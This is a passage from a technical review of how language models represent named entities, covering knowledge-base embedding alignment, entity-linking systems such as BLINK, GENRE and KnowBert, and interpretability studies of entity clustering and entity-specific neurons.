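The vectors take up much less of the input than the text, which averaged 130 tokens per entity. But the comparison on Wikipedia sentences favours ConceptFormer, because its network had trained on similar sentences and GPT-2 had not been trained to use the text. On synthetic sentences, the text did slightly better.

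### Training both encoders together

Instead of fitting a map between two finished spaces, researchers can train the spaces to match. Sakhovskiy and Tutubalina (2025), in *BALI*, did this for medical concepts. A text encoder turns a mention in a sentence into a vector $e_i$, and a graph encoder turns the concept's neighbours in a medical knowledge base, UMLS, into a vector $g_i$. For a batch of $B$ such pairs, training reduces a contrastive loss, which in its standard form is

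$$-\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(e_i,g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(\cos(e_i,g_j)/\tau)}$$

The loss is low when each mention is closer to its own concept than to the others in the batch, and the constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss penalises wrong concepts that are close to the mention. The text encoder is also still trained to predict hidden words. After training, only the text encoder is kept, so using it requires no knowledge base.

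This training raised the accuracy of PubMedBERT, a biomedical model, from 67.8% to 74.0% on a set of yes-or-no questions. Training on the same sentences without the contrastive loss gave 70.6%, so the alignment accounts for a little over half of the gain. The model's accuracy at matching mentions to concepts rose by an average of 13.1 points across five datasets, although it wasn't trained on that task.

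The training harmed some models. SapBERT had already learned to group the synonyms in UMLS, but its score for matching descriptions of drug side effects in tweets fell from 39.6% to 28.0%. Sakhovskiy and Tutubalina suggest that the alignment disturbed these groups. Joint training also changes the hidden states, so a good match afterwards is weak evidence about the original model.

### Does one map fit every word?

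Methods that fit a single linear map assume that the same matrix suits every word. Nakashole and Flauger (2018), in *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation*, tested this assumption with static embeddings. They chose a few English words, gathered the words closest to each, and compared a map trained on all the groups with maps trained on one group each. The table shows how often the correct translation was among the ten nearest words.

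| Group around | Translation into | One map for all groups | Map for this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| "multivitamins" | German | 58.3% | 68.2% |
| "dinosaur" | German | 63.2% | 77.1% |
| "copenhagen" | German | 38.5% | 67.4% |
| "hydroxides" | Portuguese | 77.3% | 77.1% |
| "gerardo" | Portuguese | 32.3% | 56.3% |
| "femoralis" | Swedish | 85.3% | 83.4% |
| "kristoffersen" | Swedish | 24.3% | 57.1% |

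A map trained on one group could fail badly on another. The "multivitamins" map got only 14.7% right on the "dinosaur" group. The shared map did about as well as the local ones for some groups, but it trailed them by 24 to 33 points for the four groups around a place or personal name, and by at most 14 points for any other group. Most of the other groups were about biology or medicine, so the shared map may have had too few names to learn from. E-BERT carries a similar risk, because it trains its map on words and then applies it to entities. Its average scores don't show which entities the map puts in the wrong place.

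One reason for such failures is that the same items can have different neighbours in the two spaces. *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018) linked frequent English nouns to their nearest neighbours and did the same for their Spanish translations. The two patterns of links matched in only one of ten samples.

A rotation preserves all distances, so it can't align two spaces whose distances differ. For example, if "Georgia" is closer to "Atlanta" than to "Armenia" in a language model, but the country's anchor is closer to Armenia's than to Atlanta's, no rotation can take all three names to their anchors. A least-squares map can stretch the space, but a change that brings "Georgia" closer to its anchor may move other names away from theirs. One remedy is to change how the vectors are trained. In *IsoVec*, Marchisio, Verma and colleagues (2022) trained static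 embeddings in different languages to have more similar geometry, which improved translation.

### What the map can add

A good fit can also be misleading. If the model's vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, least squares can match them perfectly to any anchors, even random ones. The fit to Tbilisi and Atlanta was perfect for this reason, with only two pairs in two dimensions. With hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the same can happen with up to 4,096 entities. Researchers therefore need to test the map on entities left out of the fit. They can also shuffle the anchors and refit the map, which should reduce accuracy on the left-out entities to chance.

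Even a map that passes these tests can supply information that the model lacks. ConceptFormer's vectors carry facts from Wikidata, so a correct answer may show only that GPT-2 can use facts it is given. Maps from hidden states to the knowledge base have the same problem. If a map takes a hidden state to the anchor for Marie Curie, a researcher can look up her field of work in the knowledge base, but the hidden state may contain little more than her name.

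## How does entity linking choose a knowledge-base entry?

Several of the methods described so far require knowing in advance which entity a mention refers to. For example, to compute an average vector for the country Georgia, a researcher first has to separate its mentions from those of the US state. Entity linking automates this by finding the mentions in a text and assigning each one to a knowledge-base entry, or to none.

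### The four steps

A linker typically handles a sentence like "Georgia elected a new governor" in four steps:

1. Mention detection marks "Georgia" as text that may refer to an entity.
2. Candidate generation produces a short list of entries, such as the country and the US state.
3. Disambiguation uses the rest of the text to rank the candidates. Here, "governor" points to the state.
4. A final decision either accepts the top candidate or concludes that no entry fits.

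Datasets differ in what they count as a mention. AIDA, a widely used set of news articles, labels names but not common nouns, while some other datasets also label pronouns and phrases such as "the governor". Many tests avoid this problem by marking the mentions in advance, so their scores don't account for mentions a linker would have missed.

Candidate generation limits the later steps, because disambiguation can't choose an entry that isn't on the candidate list. Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026) measured this limit in *Select, Don't Train* using ZELDA, a collection of English test sets. BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, put the right entry among its top 16 candidates for 90.4% of mentions on average. VERBALIZED, a neural linker used here only to find candidates, did so for 95.1%.

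### Scoring the candidates

In a simple neural linker, the mention has a vector $m$ and each entry has a vector $e_i$ of the same length. Their dot product is the entry's context score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i\mid m)=\frac{\exp(m\cdot e_i)}{\sum_j\exp(m\cdot e_j)}$$

*Reasoning Over Virtual Knowledge Bases With Open Predicate Relations* (Sun, Verga and colleagues, 2021) uses this rule with a table of the million entities that Wikipedia mentions most often. A learned matrix converts the hidden state at the mention's first token into $m$, and training raises the probability of the right entity.

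A linker can also use a prior, which is how often the name refers to each entry regardless of context. Links in Wikipedia are a common source of priors. One way to combine a prior $p_i$ with a context score $s_i$ is

$$P(i\mid m)=\frac{p_i\,e^{s_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose that "Georgia" refers to the country 60% of the time and to the state 40% of the time, and that the sentence about the governor gives them context scores of 1 and 3. The probability of the state is then

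$$\frac{0.4\,e^{3}}{0.6\,e^{1}+0.4\,e^{3}}\approx\frac{8.03}{1.63+8.03}\approx 0.83$$

With equal context scores, the probabilities would stay at 0.6 and 0.4. The state becomes more probable than the country once its context score is higher by more than $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$. If a name referred to one entity 99% of the time, the other would need a context score about 4.6 higher, so a strong prior can prevent a rare entity from being chosen even when the context favours it.

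### When no entry fits

The softmax probabilities add up to 1 even if every candidate is wrong. They also depend only on the differences between scores, so context scores of −9 and −7 would again give the state a probability of 0.83. If a text about the painter Georgia O'Keeffe calls her "Georgia" and the list contains only the two places, one of them will still get the higher probability. To avoid this, a linker can require a minimum score before the softmax, or add "none of these" to the list.

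Current linkers are poor at detecting when the right entry is missing from the candidates. When Polat and colleagues used BM25 to find candidates, the right entry was missing for 9.6% of mentions. GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, detected 45% of these cases on average and chose a wrong entry for the rest.

A harder test uses ESCO, a catalogue of occupational skills, where 813 of 1,824 mentions have no entry. Always answering "no entry" would score 44.6%. Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) found in *LELA* that no linker matched this score. The best version of their own system, which uses a language model without training it for the task, scored 39.4%.

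### Separate encoders, joint encoding and generated names

Researchers still often compare entity linkers with two older systems, BLINK and GENRE. *Scalable Zero-shot Entity Linking with Dense Entity Retrieval* (Wu, Petroni and colleagues, 2019) introduced BLINK, which has two separate BERT encoders, one for the mention with its surrounding text and one for the entry's title and description. The dot product of their outputs is the context score. Training includes wrong entries that the model had ranked highly, which might include the country when the mention refers to the state.

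Because the entry's vector doesn't depend on the mention, BLINK can compute all 5.9 million Wikipedia vectors once and then search them in about two milliseconds. But each text has to fit into one vector before the comparison, so BLINK passes up to 100 candidates to a third BERT model, which processes the mention's text and the entry's description together. Attention can then connect "governor" directly to a phrase such as "state in the United States". This joint encoding has to run separately for every candidate, but it raised accuracy from 92.9% to 94.5% on TACKBP-2010, a set of news and web texts.

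GENRE, from De Cao, Izacard and colleagues (2020), in *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval*, generates the entry's title one token at a time. If the title $y$ has $N$ tokens and $x$ is the text with the mention marked, the score is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{N}P(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

A prefix tree of all valid titles limits which token GENRE can generate next. After "Georgia (", for instance, it could continue with "country" or "U.S. state" but not with anything that would produce a nonexistent title. GENRE doesn't need to store entity vectors, which would take about 24 GB for Wikipedia, and adding an entity only requires adding its title. Across six test sets without ready-made candidate lists, GENRE averaged a score of 85.1, compared with 77.0 for BLINK.

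Titles are less useful when they reveal little about the entity. Haffoudhi and colleagues collected results on ZESHEL, a test built from fan wikis on subjects such as *Star Trek* and Lego, for linkers with no training on such wikis. GENRE scored 47%, and BLINK, which also uses descriptions, scored 74%.

### Linkers based on large language models

Most recent systems give a language model a numbered list of candidates with short descriptions and ask it to choose one. The table compares such systems with earlier ones on ZELDA. The last column covers only "overshadowed" mentions, where a more popular entity shares the name.

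| Linker | ZELDA average | Overshadowed mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent entity for each name | 64.7 | 14.9 |
| GENRE, trained on ZELDA's data | 77.2 | 37.3 |
| LELA with Qwen3-30B-A3B, no training | 77.5 | 48.8 |
| VERBALIZED alone | 82.3 | 66.3 |
| BM25 candidates, GPT-5.4-mini chooses | 86.3 | 74.8 |
| VERBALIZED candidates, GPT-5.4-mini chooses | 88.5 | 83.8 |

LELA scores lower partly because of its candidate entities. Haffoudhi and colleagues used the lists supplied with ZELDA, which cap the score on overshadowed mentions at 56.7, while Polat and colleagues searched for their own candidates.

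LELA did better on ZESHEL, where its best version scored 83.1%, slightly above the best linker trained on similar wikis. However, this score covers only the 68% of mentions whose correct entry was on the supplied list. Over all mentions, the accuracy would be roughly 57%. The method is also slow, at 44 seconds per mention, because the model writes out its reasoning ten times and takes a majority vote. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, turning off the reasoning cut LELA's score from 76.8% to 54.2%. *LELA* (2026) also presents an end-to-end version, a software library that finds the mentions as well as linking them.

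Using the language model only for hard cases can reduce computation. Li, Galimov and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the Power of Large Language Models in Entity Linking*, trained a classifier to send easy mentions to ReFinED, a faster linker. "Washington" in a radio news report is easy, while "Target" in a list of share prices is hard, because several companies, films and books share the name. With Claude 3 Haiku handling the hard cases, the combination beat ReFinED alone on four of six test sets. Routing cut the language model's input by 48% to 65%.

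### Where linkers go wrong

Error rates are highest for rare entities. In *Think Before You Link*, Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig (2026) had a language model search Wikipedia repeatedly before linking mentions. The texts were in five languages, and each came with an image. The model linked 87.9% of mentions correctly, compared with 81.1% for the previous best system. They called an entity rare if it was in the bottom 5% on any of 15 measures, such as page views or the number of Wikidata statements. The error rate was 31.1% for rare entities and 8.4% for the others.

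In 72% of the errors, the search never returned the right entry. For example, the model mistook 米, a Japanese newspaper abbreviation for the United States, for a surname, so it never searched for the country. In another 23.5% of the errors, the model considered the right entry but rejected it. Reasoning without search made no significant difference on rare entities. Adding search to the reasoning model raised accuracy by 18.8 points for entities with articles in few languages and by 3.8 points overall.

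A linker can also choose a popular entity over the correct one when both are candidates. In football reports, GPT-5.4-mini repeatedly linked "England" to the country even when the national team was on the list. *Harnessing Deep LLM Participation for Robust Entity Linking* (2025) reports that its system sometimes made a different error, choosing an entity that was too broad or too narrow, often after over-explaining the mention.

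Some apparent errors are mistakes in the test data. *It's All About the Confidence* (2026), a study of historical documents, examined 100 supposed errors and found that 18 were correct answers, mostly counted as errors because annotators had wrongly marked the mention as having no entry. Judgements that a label is wrong can also be doubtful. *Harnessing Deep LLM Participation* treats "Lady Gaga" as a wrong label for "Stefani" and prefers Gwen Stefani, but Lady Gaga's given name is Stefani.

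### KnowBert puts the linker inside the model

E-BERT adds an entity's vector to a model's input, but someone has to identify the entity first. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Enhanced Contextual Word Representations*, built a version of BERT that does its own linking. In the Wikipedia version of this system, KnowBert, the linker sits between layers 10 and 11 of BERT's 12 layers and works as follows:

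1. A fixed dictionary proposes possible mentions, with up to 30 candidate entities for each.
2. The linker pools the hidden states of each mention into one vector. A small network then scores each candidate from its prior and the dot product of its vector with the mention's.
3. The linker drops candidates below a minimum score, applies a softmax to the rest and uses the probabilities to average their entity vectors. If no candidate remains, it uses a special "no entity" vector.
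4. It adds the result to the mention's vector, and attention carries this information to the other tokens.

KnowBert can therefore combine the vectors of several entities instead of choosing one. With the probabilities from the earlier example, "Georgia" would receive 0.83 times the state's vector plus 0.17 times the country's.

A version of KnowBert with both Wikipedia and WordNet was much better than BERT at filling gaps in sentences made from Wikidata facts. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right word always comes first, was 0.31, compared with 0.09 for the BERT model it started from. It was worse at entity linking than a dedicated system, scoring 73.7 on AIDA compared with 82.6. Peters and colleagues suggest that this is because KnowBert also links common nouns, which AIDA does not label.

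KnowBert's probabilities show directly which entity vectors entered its computation. An external linker can't show this for another model. But as with BALI, the training also changed the model, so the probabilities are not evidence about the original BERT.

### Several vectors for one entity

Most of these linkers give each entity at most one vector, although texts may describe the same person as a scientist in one place and a dissident in another. Vasilyev, Dauenhauer and colleagues (2022), in *Named Entity Linking with Entity Representation by Multiple Embeddings*, instead stored a small set of contextual embeddings for each entity. They clustered the embeddings of its known mentions and kept the one nearest the centre of each cluster. A new mention $m$ gets the score

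$$S=\max_i\frac{m\cdot e_i}{T}$$

where all vectors have length 1 and $T$ adjusts for how similar the entity's own vectors are to each other. The linker accepts the best entity only if $S$ reaches a minimum.

Keeping the vectors separate avoids the problem with "bank", where the average matched neither use exactly. An average could also closely match a new mention whose vector lies between those of two known uses, even though the mention resembles neither.

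On a dataset of people and places with shared names, four vectors per entity were enough for mentions in news. The number of known mentions per entity mattered more. Requiring at least ten gave far fewer errors than requiring five, but it also shrank the knowledge base from 2,129 entities to 318 by excluding rarely mentioned ones. When Vasilyev and colleagues added wrong mentions to half of the entities, the linker more often assigned entries to mentions that had no correct entry.

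*MuVER* (2021) builds several vectors for each entity from its description instead of its mentions. This could work better for rare entities if they have detailed descriptions.

### What linking contributes to interpretability

For someone studying a language model, a linker is mainly useful for labelling each mention of an entity. With these labels, they can average the hidden states for one entity, or train a probe that separates the two Georgias. *LMEnt* labels entities in training data by combining Wikipedia's links, an entity linker and a tool that connects words like "he" to earlier names. A manual check of 112 labelled mentions found three errors, including one that linked an outlaw called George Kilroy to a science fiction story. With so small a sample, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. The check covered only labelled mentions, so it doesn't show how many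 the method missed.

Even perfect labels would not show that the model under study makes the same distinctions, because the linker is usually a different model and often has more information. In "Georgia elected a new governor", a linker can use the word "governor" to correctly label "Georgia" as the US state. A text-generating model can't have made that distinction at "Georgia", because "governor" comes too late to affect its hidden state there.

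Having the same language model do the linking doesn't remove the problem, because the prompt supplies candidates and descriptions that ordinary text lacks. When Haffoudhi and colleagues left out the descriptions, LELA's best score on ZESHEL fell from 83.1% to 72.9%. A linker can also get many labels right without using context, as shown by the 64.7 score for always choosing the most frequent entity.

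A linker's errors on rare entities can bias any analysis that uses its labels. Suppose a model separates all entities perfectly and a probe identifies them without error, but the labels have the error rates that Pengpun and colleagues found. The probe's output would match the labels for about 92% of mentions of common entities and 69% of mentions of rare ones. The model would seem to separate rare entities less well, although the linker's errors caused the whole gap.

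Linking errors can also bias the probe's score upward. If the linker and the model both confuse a rare entity with a famous namesake, the probe's wrong answer will match the wrong label and count as correct. Mislabelled mentions also distort averages, since the rare entity's token vectors are included in the famous entity's average. Checking a sample of labels by hand, separately for rare and common entities, would show how large these effects could be.

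## Do language models form one representation per entity?

Once each mention has an entity label, researchers can test whether a model's hidden states distinguish entities. "One representation per entity" could mean that the hidden states for an entity's mentions lie close together and away from those of other entities, or that a particular part of the network becomes active whenever a text mentions the entity. Researchers have found some evidence of both, but in both cases the results still depend on which name the text uses.

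### From word pieces to whole words

A model usually has to assemble an entity's name from several tokens before it can represent the entity. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found signs of this in the early layers of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They trained linear probes to identify a token and its neighbours from the token's hidden state. At the last token of a name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes quickly lost the ability to identify that token and the ones before it. The same happened at the last token of multi-token words such as "northeastern", but not at other tokens. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the separate tokens with a representation of the whole.

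Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether a whole word can be recovered from the hidden state at its last token. They inserted that state into a prompt for repeating the word and ran the prompt through Llama-2-7B. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the full word 64% of the time. For about 23% of the words, no layer's state produced the correct word, so the model may not have whole-word representations for them.

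These two results could both be true, even though a model shouldn't be able to write out tokens that a state has lost. Feucht and colleagues' probes learned from ordinary text how a state encodes individual tokens, so they might fail to read a state that encodes "northeastern" as a unit, while the model could still spell the word from that state.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, took words that are normally one token, split them into pieces, and checked whether the late-layer state at the last piece resembled the model's usual state for the word. Llama-2-7B reconstructs "poor" well from "po" and "or", but not "error" from "err" and "or". Both words end in the same token, so the difference must come from the first token. The researchers used activation patching on many such pairs of words, copying the output of the second layer's attention from the successful word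 into the unsuccessful one. This closed 53% of the gap towards the successful word's usual state.

For pairs that share their first token instead, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap. Copying the output of the same layer's MLP, the part that processes each position separately, closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier token, and the MLP combines it with information about the last token. Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested, spread over one to ten layers.

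Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLP as retrieving a word from an internal lexicon, which would be a little like looking up an entry. Busigin and Pinter reject this because the reconstruction improved smoothly as they scaled up the MLP's output. This is weak evidence against a lookup, because scaling a retrieved vector would also have a gradual effect.

Busigin and Pinter's method needs a single-token version of each word for comparison, so it leaves out most names. Feucht and colleagues tested names, but their main test used only names the model could answer a factual question about. Morand and colleagues' experiments on recovering names also suggest that models have mechanisms specific to entities. But none of this work shows whether a model distinguishes entities that share a name.

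### Do mentions of the same entity group together?

Sakata and colleagues tested this directly with GPT-2, two sizes of Llama-2, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Their dataset has about 7,800 entities and 160,000 mentions, or roughly 20 mentions per entity. They took the hidden state at each mention's last token, giving the model each sentence twice, as described earlier. They then measured how well the states group by entity:

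1. Average the states of each entity's mentions to get a centre for that entity.
2. Assign every mention to the nearest centre.
3. Compare these assignments with the entity labels.

Let $C_e$ be the mentions nearest to entity $e$'s centre, and $T_e$ the mentions that really refer to $e$. Purity measures how far one entity dominates the group, and inverse purity measures how many of the entity's own mentions are in it:

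$$P_e=\frac{\max_k|C_e\cap T_k|}{|C_e|}\qquad I_e=\frac{|C_e\cap T_e|}{|T_e|}$$

The final score, F1, combines the two as $2PI/(P+I)$, and is 1 if the groups match the entities exactly.

Suppose a dataset has 60 mentions of the country Georgia and 40 of the state. If the vectors for 54 of the country's mentions and 4 of the state's are nearest to the country's centre, the country's group has 58 members. Its purity is 54/58 (0.93), its inverse purity is 54/60 (0.90), and its F1 is about 0.92.

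Sakata and colleagues calculated F1 at different levels of mention ambiguity and mention variability. They summarised each set of results by the area under its curve, roughly an average over the levels. The table compares some of the models with three simpler kinds of vector.

| Vectors | Under ambiguity | Under variability |
|---|---|---|
| Random, different for every occurrence | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Random, the same for every use of a name | 0.38 | 0.41 |
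| FastText (static embeddings) | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2, best layer | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 0 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 8 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Llama-2-13B, best layer | 0.89 | 0.84 |

The increase from layer 0 to layer 8 in Llama-2-7B must come from context, because every occurrence of "Georgia" has the same starting vector. When plotted, the vectors for the two Georgias were mixed together at layer 0 and clearly separate at layer 8.

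Most of the improvement under ambiguity came from the first layer, which raised the score from 0.38 to 0.81. Under variability, the score was only 0.47 after one layer and 0.70 after two. A few nearby words may be enough to tell one Georgia from the other, while connecting two names for the same thing may take more processing.

All five models' scores dropped noticeably when an entity's names were very different from each other (variability above 0.8). For example, Llama-2-7B had an F1 of only 0.5 for the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as "Taugrés".

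### How much of the separation comes from the method?

A high F1 doesn't always show that the vectors contain information about entities. With 4,096 numbers per vector, random vectors scored 0.99, higher than Llama-2-7B's 0.93. This happens because each mention helps determine its own entity's centre. Suppose that every entity has $n$ mentions, and that each mention's vector consists of $d$ independent random numbers with variance 1. The expected squared distances from a mention to the centres are then

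$$d\left(1-\frac1n\right)\ \text{to its own centre}\qquad d\left(1+\frac1n\right)\ \text{to any other}$$

With 20 mentions per entity, these are $0.95d$ and $1.05d$. When $d$ is 4,096, random variation is small compared with this gap, so nearly every mention is closest to its own centre. When $d$ is 20, random variation is large enough to hide the gap, and the F1 for random vectors falls to 0.01.

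Sakata and colleagues therefore reduced the models' vectors to 20 numbers before making the main comparisons. They used linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds directions that put the averages of labelled groups far apart relative to the spread within each group. The labels were the entities, so the projection applied to the models' vectors was chosen using the correct answers, while the random vectors were generated directly with 20 numbers each. It would be fairer to generate random vectors with 4,096 numbers and reduce them with LDA too, or to shuffle the entity labels before fitting the projection to the models' vectors.

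Sakata and colleagues also report no held-out test for the projection or the centres. They seem to have used the same mentions to fit both and to compute the score. They did hold out a fifth of the mentions to test a linear probe trained to identify entities, and the probe reached an F1 of about 0.9. But the probe also used the reduced vectors, and they don't say whether they fitted LDA before setting the test mentions aside. If they did, the test mentions' labels had already influenced the vectors used to test the probe.

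FastText is a better baseline because its vectors also went through LDA. Over the whole dataset, its F1 in 20 dimensions was 0.85, the same as GPT-2's and not far below Llama-2-7B's 0.91. FastText uses only the name, so much of the overall score doesn't require context. The scores under variability are more informative. Llama-2-7B scored 0.82, well above FastText's 0.61, but GPT-2 was only slightly higher than FastText at 0.66.

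FastText is a weak baseline for ambiguous names because it can't separate two uses of the same name. The strongest baseline uses random vectors that differ at every occurrence. It scores 0.67, which Sakata and colleagues call coincidental. The score is probably this high because most ambiguous names in the dataset have only a few possible entities. The models score 0.80 to 0.89, so their lead over this baseline is much smaller than their lead over FastText.

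GPT-2's starting vectors also suggest that irrelevant variation can raise the score. They scored 0.54 under ambiguity, compared with 0.38 for Llama-2-7B's. GPT-2 adds a token's position to its starting vector, so two occurrences of "Georgia" differ even before the model uses any context, although position probably does little to identify which Georgia the writer means.

Chance is unlikely to explain the larger models' scores under variability, because each mention had to be closer to its own entity's centre than to any of thousands of others. But topic could explain part of the scores. Mentions of a basketball team tend to occur near other words about basketball, and a hidden state that encoded those words would be closer to the team's other mentions even if the model had not identified the team. A stricter test would compare entities that share both a name and a topic, such as two footballers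 with the same surname.

### Do the groups affect the model's answers?

If similar hidden states lead to similar answers, a model should be more consistent about entities whose mentions have similar hidden states. Sakata and colleagues chose 20 organisations that each had similar names and 20 that each had dissimilar names, and asked Llama-2-7B where each organisation was headquartered and when it was founded. For each organisation, they measured how often the model gave its most common answer across that organisation's names. This averaged 71% for organisations with similar names and 39% for those with dissimilar names.

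This fits the idea that scattered hidden states cause inconsistent answers, but the experiment did not change the states to see whether the answers changed. Dissimilar names might also be rarer or have other meanings, which could explain the inconsistency. The measure also counts small differences as inconsistent, such as when Llama-2-7B dated the "Holy Cross Brothers" to 1847 and the "Brothers of Holy Cross" to 1845.

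In a second experiment, Sakata and colleagues used activation patching in Llama-2-13B to insert a mention's hidden state at the X in "Does X refer to A or B?", where the options were the correct entity and a close neighbour. The model chose correctly up to about 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. Entities with better-separated mentions did slightly better, but the correlation was only 0.18, so separation explains about 3% of the variation in accuracy. The test was also easier than it might appear, because the model can tell some neighbours apart by name alone, such as San Diego and San Francisco, unlike the two Georgias.

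Nishida and colleagues' study of alternative names offers indirect evidence that a model's knowledge is partly shared between names. If a model stored facts separately for each name, its accuracy with "Jack Back" should depend on how often that name occurs in the training data, not on how often "David Guetta" does. They found that accuracy was related to both the frequency of the name used and the entity's total frequency under all names. They conclude that factual memory is partly, but not entirely, tied to the name used.

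Asking a model whether two names belong to the same person is a less reliable test. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) collected 601 pairs of names from Wikidata, such as a person's usual name and birth name, with each name in both the Latin alphabet and Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Marathi. When they asked Qwen2.5-7B in Marathi whether the names referred to the same person, it answered yes for 35.1% of matching pairs in the Latin alphabet and 8.5% in Devanagari. It rejected over 98% of non-matching pairs in both scripts.

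The model's hidden states distinguished matching from non-matching pairs in Devanagari, even though its answers scored low. Gopal and colleagues trained a linear probe only on hidden states from the Latin-alphabet pairs, and it reached 92.5% accuracy on the Devanagari pairs, averaged over matching and non-matching pairs. Adding a constant to the model's own score for "yes" raised the model's accuracy from 52.5% to 87.9%, so much of the problem was that it answered "no" too readily.

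Even so, these results don't establish that the two names share a representation. Both names were in the prompt, so the probe could have read a comparison between them. A classifier using only spelling features scored 93.3%. When Gopal and colleagues replaced the non-matching names with more similar-looking ones, the probe scored 90.8% and the spelling classifier scored 79.6%. The probe therefore used more than those features, but it could still have relied on subtler spelling patterns or on how familiar the names were.

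### Single neurons tied to entities

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for individual neurons in a model's MLPs that act like a "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one particular person. This is a much more specific target than a group of hidden states. Each MLP neuron computes a number from the hidden state, called its activation, which scales a fixed vector that the MLP adds back to the state.

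For each of 200 popular entities, Yona and colleagues ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They standardised these activations using 399 unrelated prompts. If $z$ is a neuron's standardised activation, its stability score is

$$S=\frac{(\text{mean of }z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of }z+\epsilon}$$

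where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The score is high for neurons that respond both strongly and consistently. Yona and colleagues called the highest-scoring neuron for each entity its candidate "entity cell".

In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six of 28 layers (layers 0 to 5). Yona and colleagues note that nothing in the architecture forces this result, but their score may favour early layers. Words such as "origin" and "role" can further change the state at "Trump" in each layer, so activations in later layers should vary more between prompts. Applying the same procedure to ordinary nouns would show whether the pattern is specific to entities.

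They also used only two prompts per entity, which makes the standard deviation unreliable. A neuron with activations of 10 and 8 has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1, for a score of 81. One with activations of 3.00 and 3.02 responds much less strongly, but its score is about 906 because the two values happen to be close.

The interventions are stronger evidence that many of the neurons matter. Yona and colleagues suppressed each neuron by multiplying its activation by numbers from 1 down to −3. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced a measure of the model's recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Trump remained at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 neurons, this kind of test substantially reduced recall about the neuron's entity without causing a general breakdown. However, multiplying by −3 makes the neuron add −3 times its usual vector, which could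 do more damage than switching it off.

In the opposite experiment, they replaced the entity's name in a question with "X" and gave that token an average entity vector. They then activated one neuron and checked whether the first token of the right answer was among the model's top five predictions. On 109 questions the model had answered correctly with the real name, activating the entity's own neuron restored 63.3% of the answers. Using the average vector alone, or activating another entity's neuron, restored 1.8%.

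The 63.3% is probably optimistic because Yona and colleagues tried nine activation strengths, up to 200 times the usual difference from the average, and kept the best one for each entity. They acknowledge that a fixed strength would be a better test. Still, the gap between 63.3% and 1.8% is large. Activating several neurons instead of one made almost no difference.

The effects were much weaker in most other models. The table shows how many of the 200 neurons passed the suppression test and how many of those restored facts when activated. The last column shows how often different forms of a name led to the same neuron.

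| Model | Passed suppression | Restored facts | Same neuron for name variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | No overall rate |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |

In Qwen2.5-7B, Yona and colleagues found that most spellings and phrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. Forms of "FBI" also shared a neuron, as did the name of Paris in several languages. The researchers conclude that these neurons respond to the entity itself rather than to a particular string of tokens. These three examples, all famous entities, are too few to show that this holds generally. Gopal and colleagues' results for less familiar names, from an instruction-tuned version of the same model, are also a reason for caution.

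In Yona and colleagues' full list of neurons, some different entities share a neuron. The city of Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share one, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan. All four passed the suppression test, so suppressing the Madrid neuron impairs recall about both the city and the club. Troy and Helen of Troy also share a neuron. The names in each pair end in the same word, which suggests that some of these neurons respond partly to the last word of a name. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons.

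### Do the groups and the neurons support the same picture?

Both studies suggest that models distinguish entities in their early layers. Sakata and colleagues' scores peaked about a fifth of the way through the models, at layers 6 to 8 in Llama-2-7B, and Yona and colleagues' neurons are in slightly earlier layers. The two findings could be parts of one process, in which a neuron adds a vector that moves the hidden state towards those of other mentions of the same entity.

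But the groups don't seem to depend on such neurons. Both studies tested the same version of Mistral-7B. Its mentions were among the best separated, with scores of 0.89 under ambiguity and 0.83 under variability. Yet only 5 of its 200 candidate neurons passed the suppression test and then restored facts when activated. Mistral-7B may spread the information about an entity over many neurons, which a search for the single best neuron would miss.

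The studies also tested different abilities. Sakata and colleagues gave the models full sentences, which often show whether "Georgia" means the country or the state. Yona and colleagues' list has only one "Georgia", and a prompt such as "The origin of Georgia" doesn't reveal which is meant, so their neuron for "Georgia" might respond to both. The list also includes the films *Up* and *Cars*, whose titles are ordinary words, so their neurons may have little to do with the films.

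Neither study found a single vector that represents an entity in every context. Sakata and colleagues found groups of different vectors, and point out that a model that gave every mention of an entity the same vector would get a perfect score without necessarily being better. It would lose what each sentence adds, such as whether a text discusses Obama as a president or as an author.

The most direct way to connect the findings would be to suppress an entity's neuron in Qwen2.5-7B and check whether the entity's mentions move away from their usual group. If the mentions stayed grouped while the model lost facts about the entity, the neuron would be helping the model recall those facts but not keeping the mentions together.

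## Is a shared spelling mistaken for a shared meaning?

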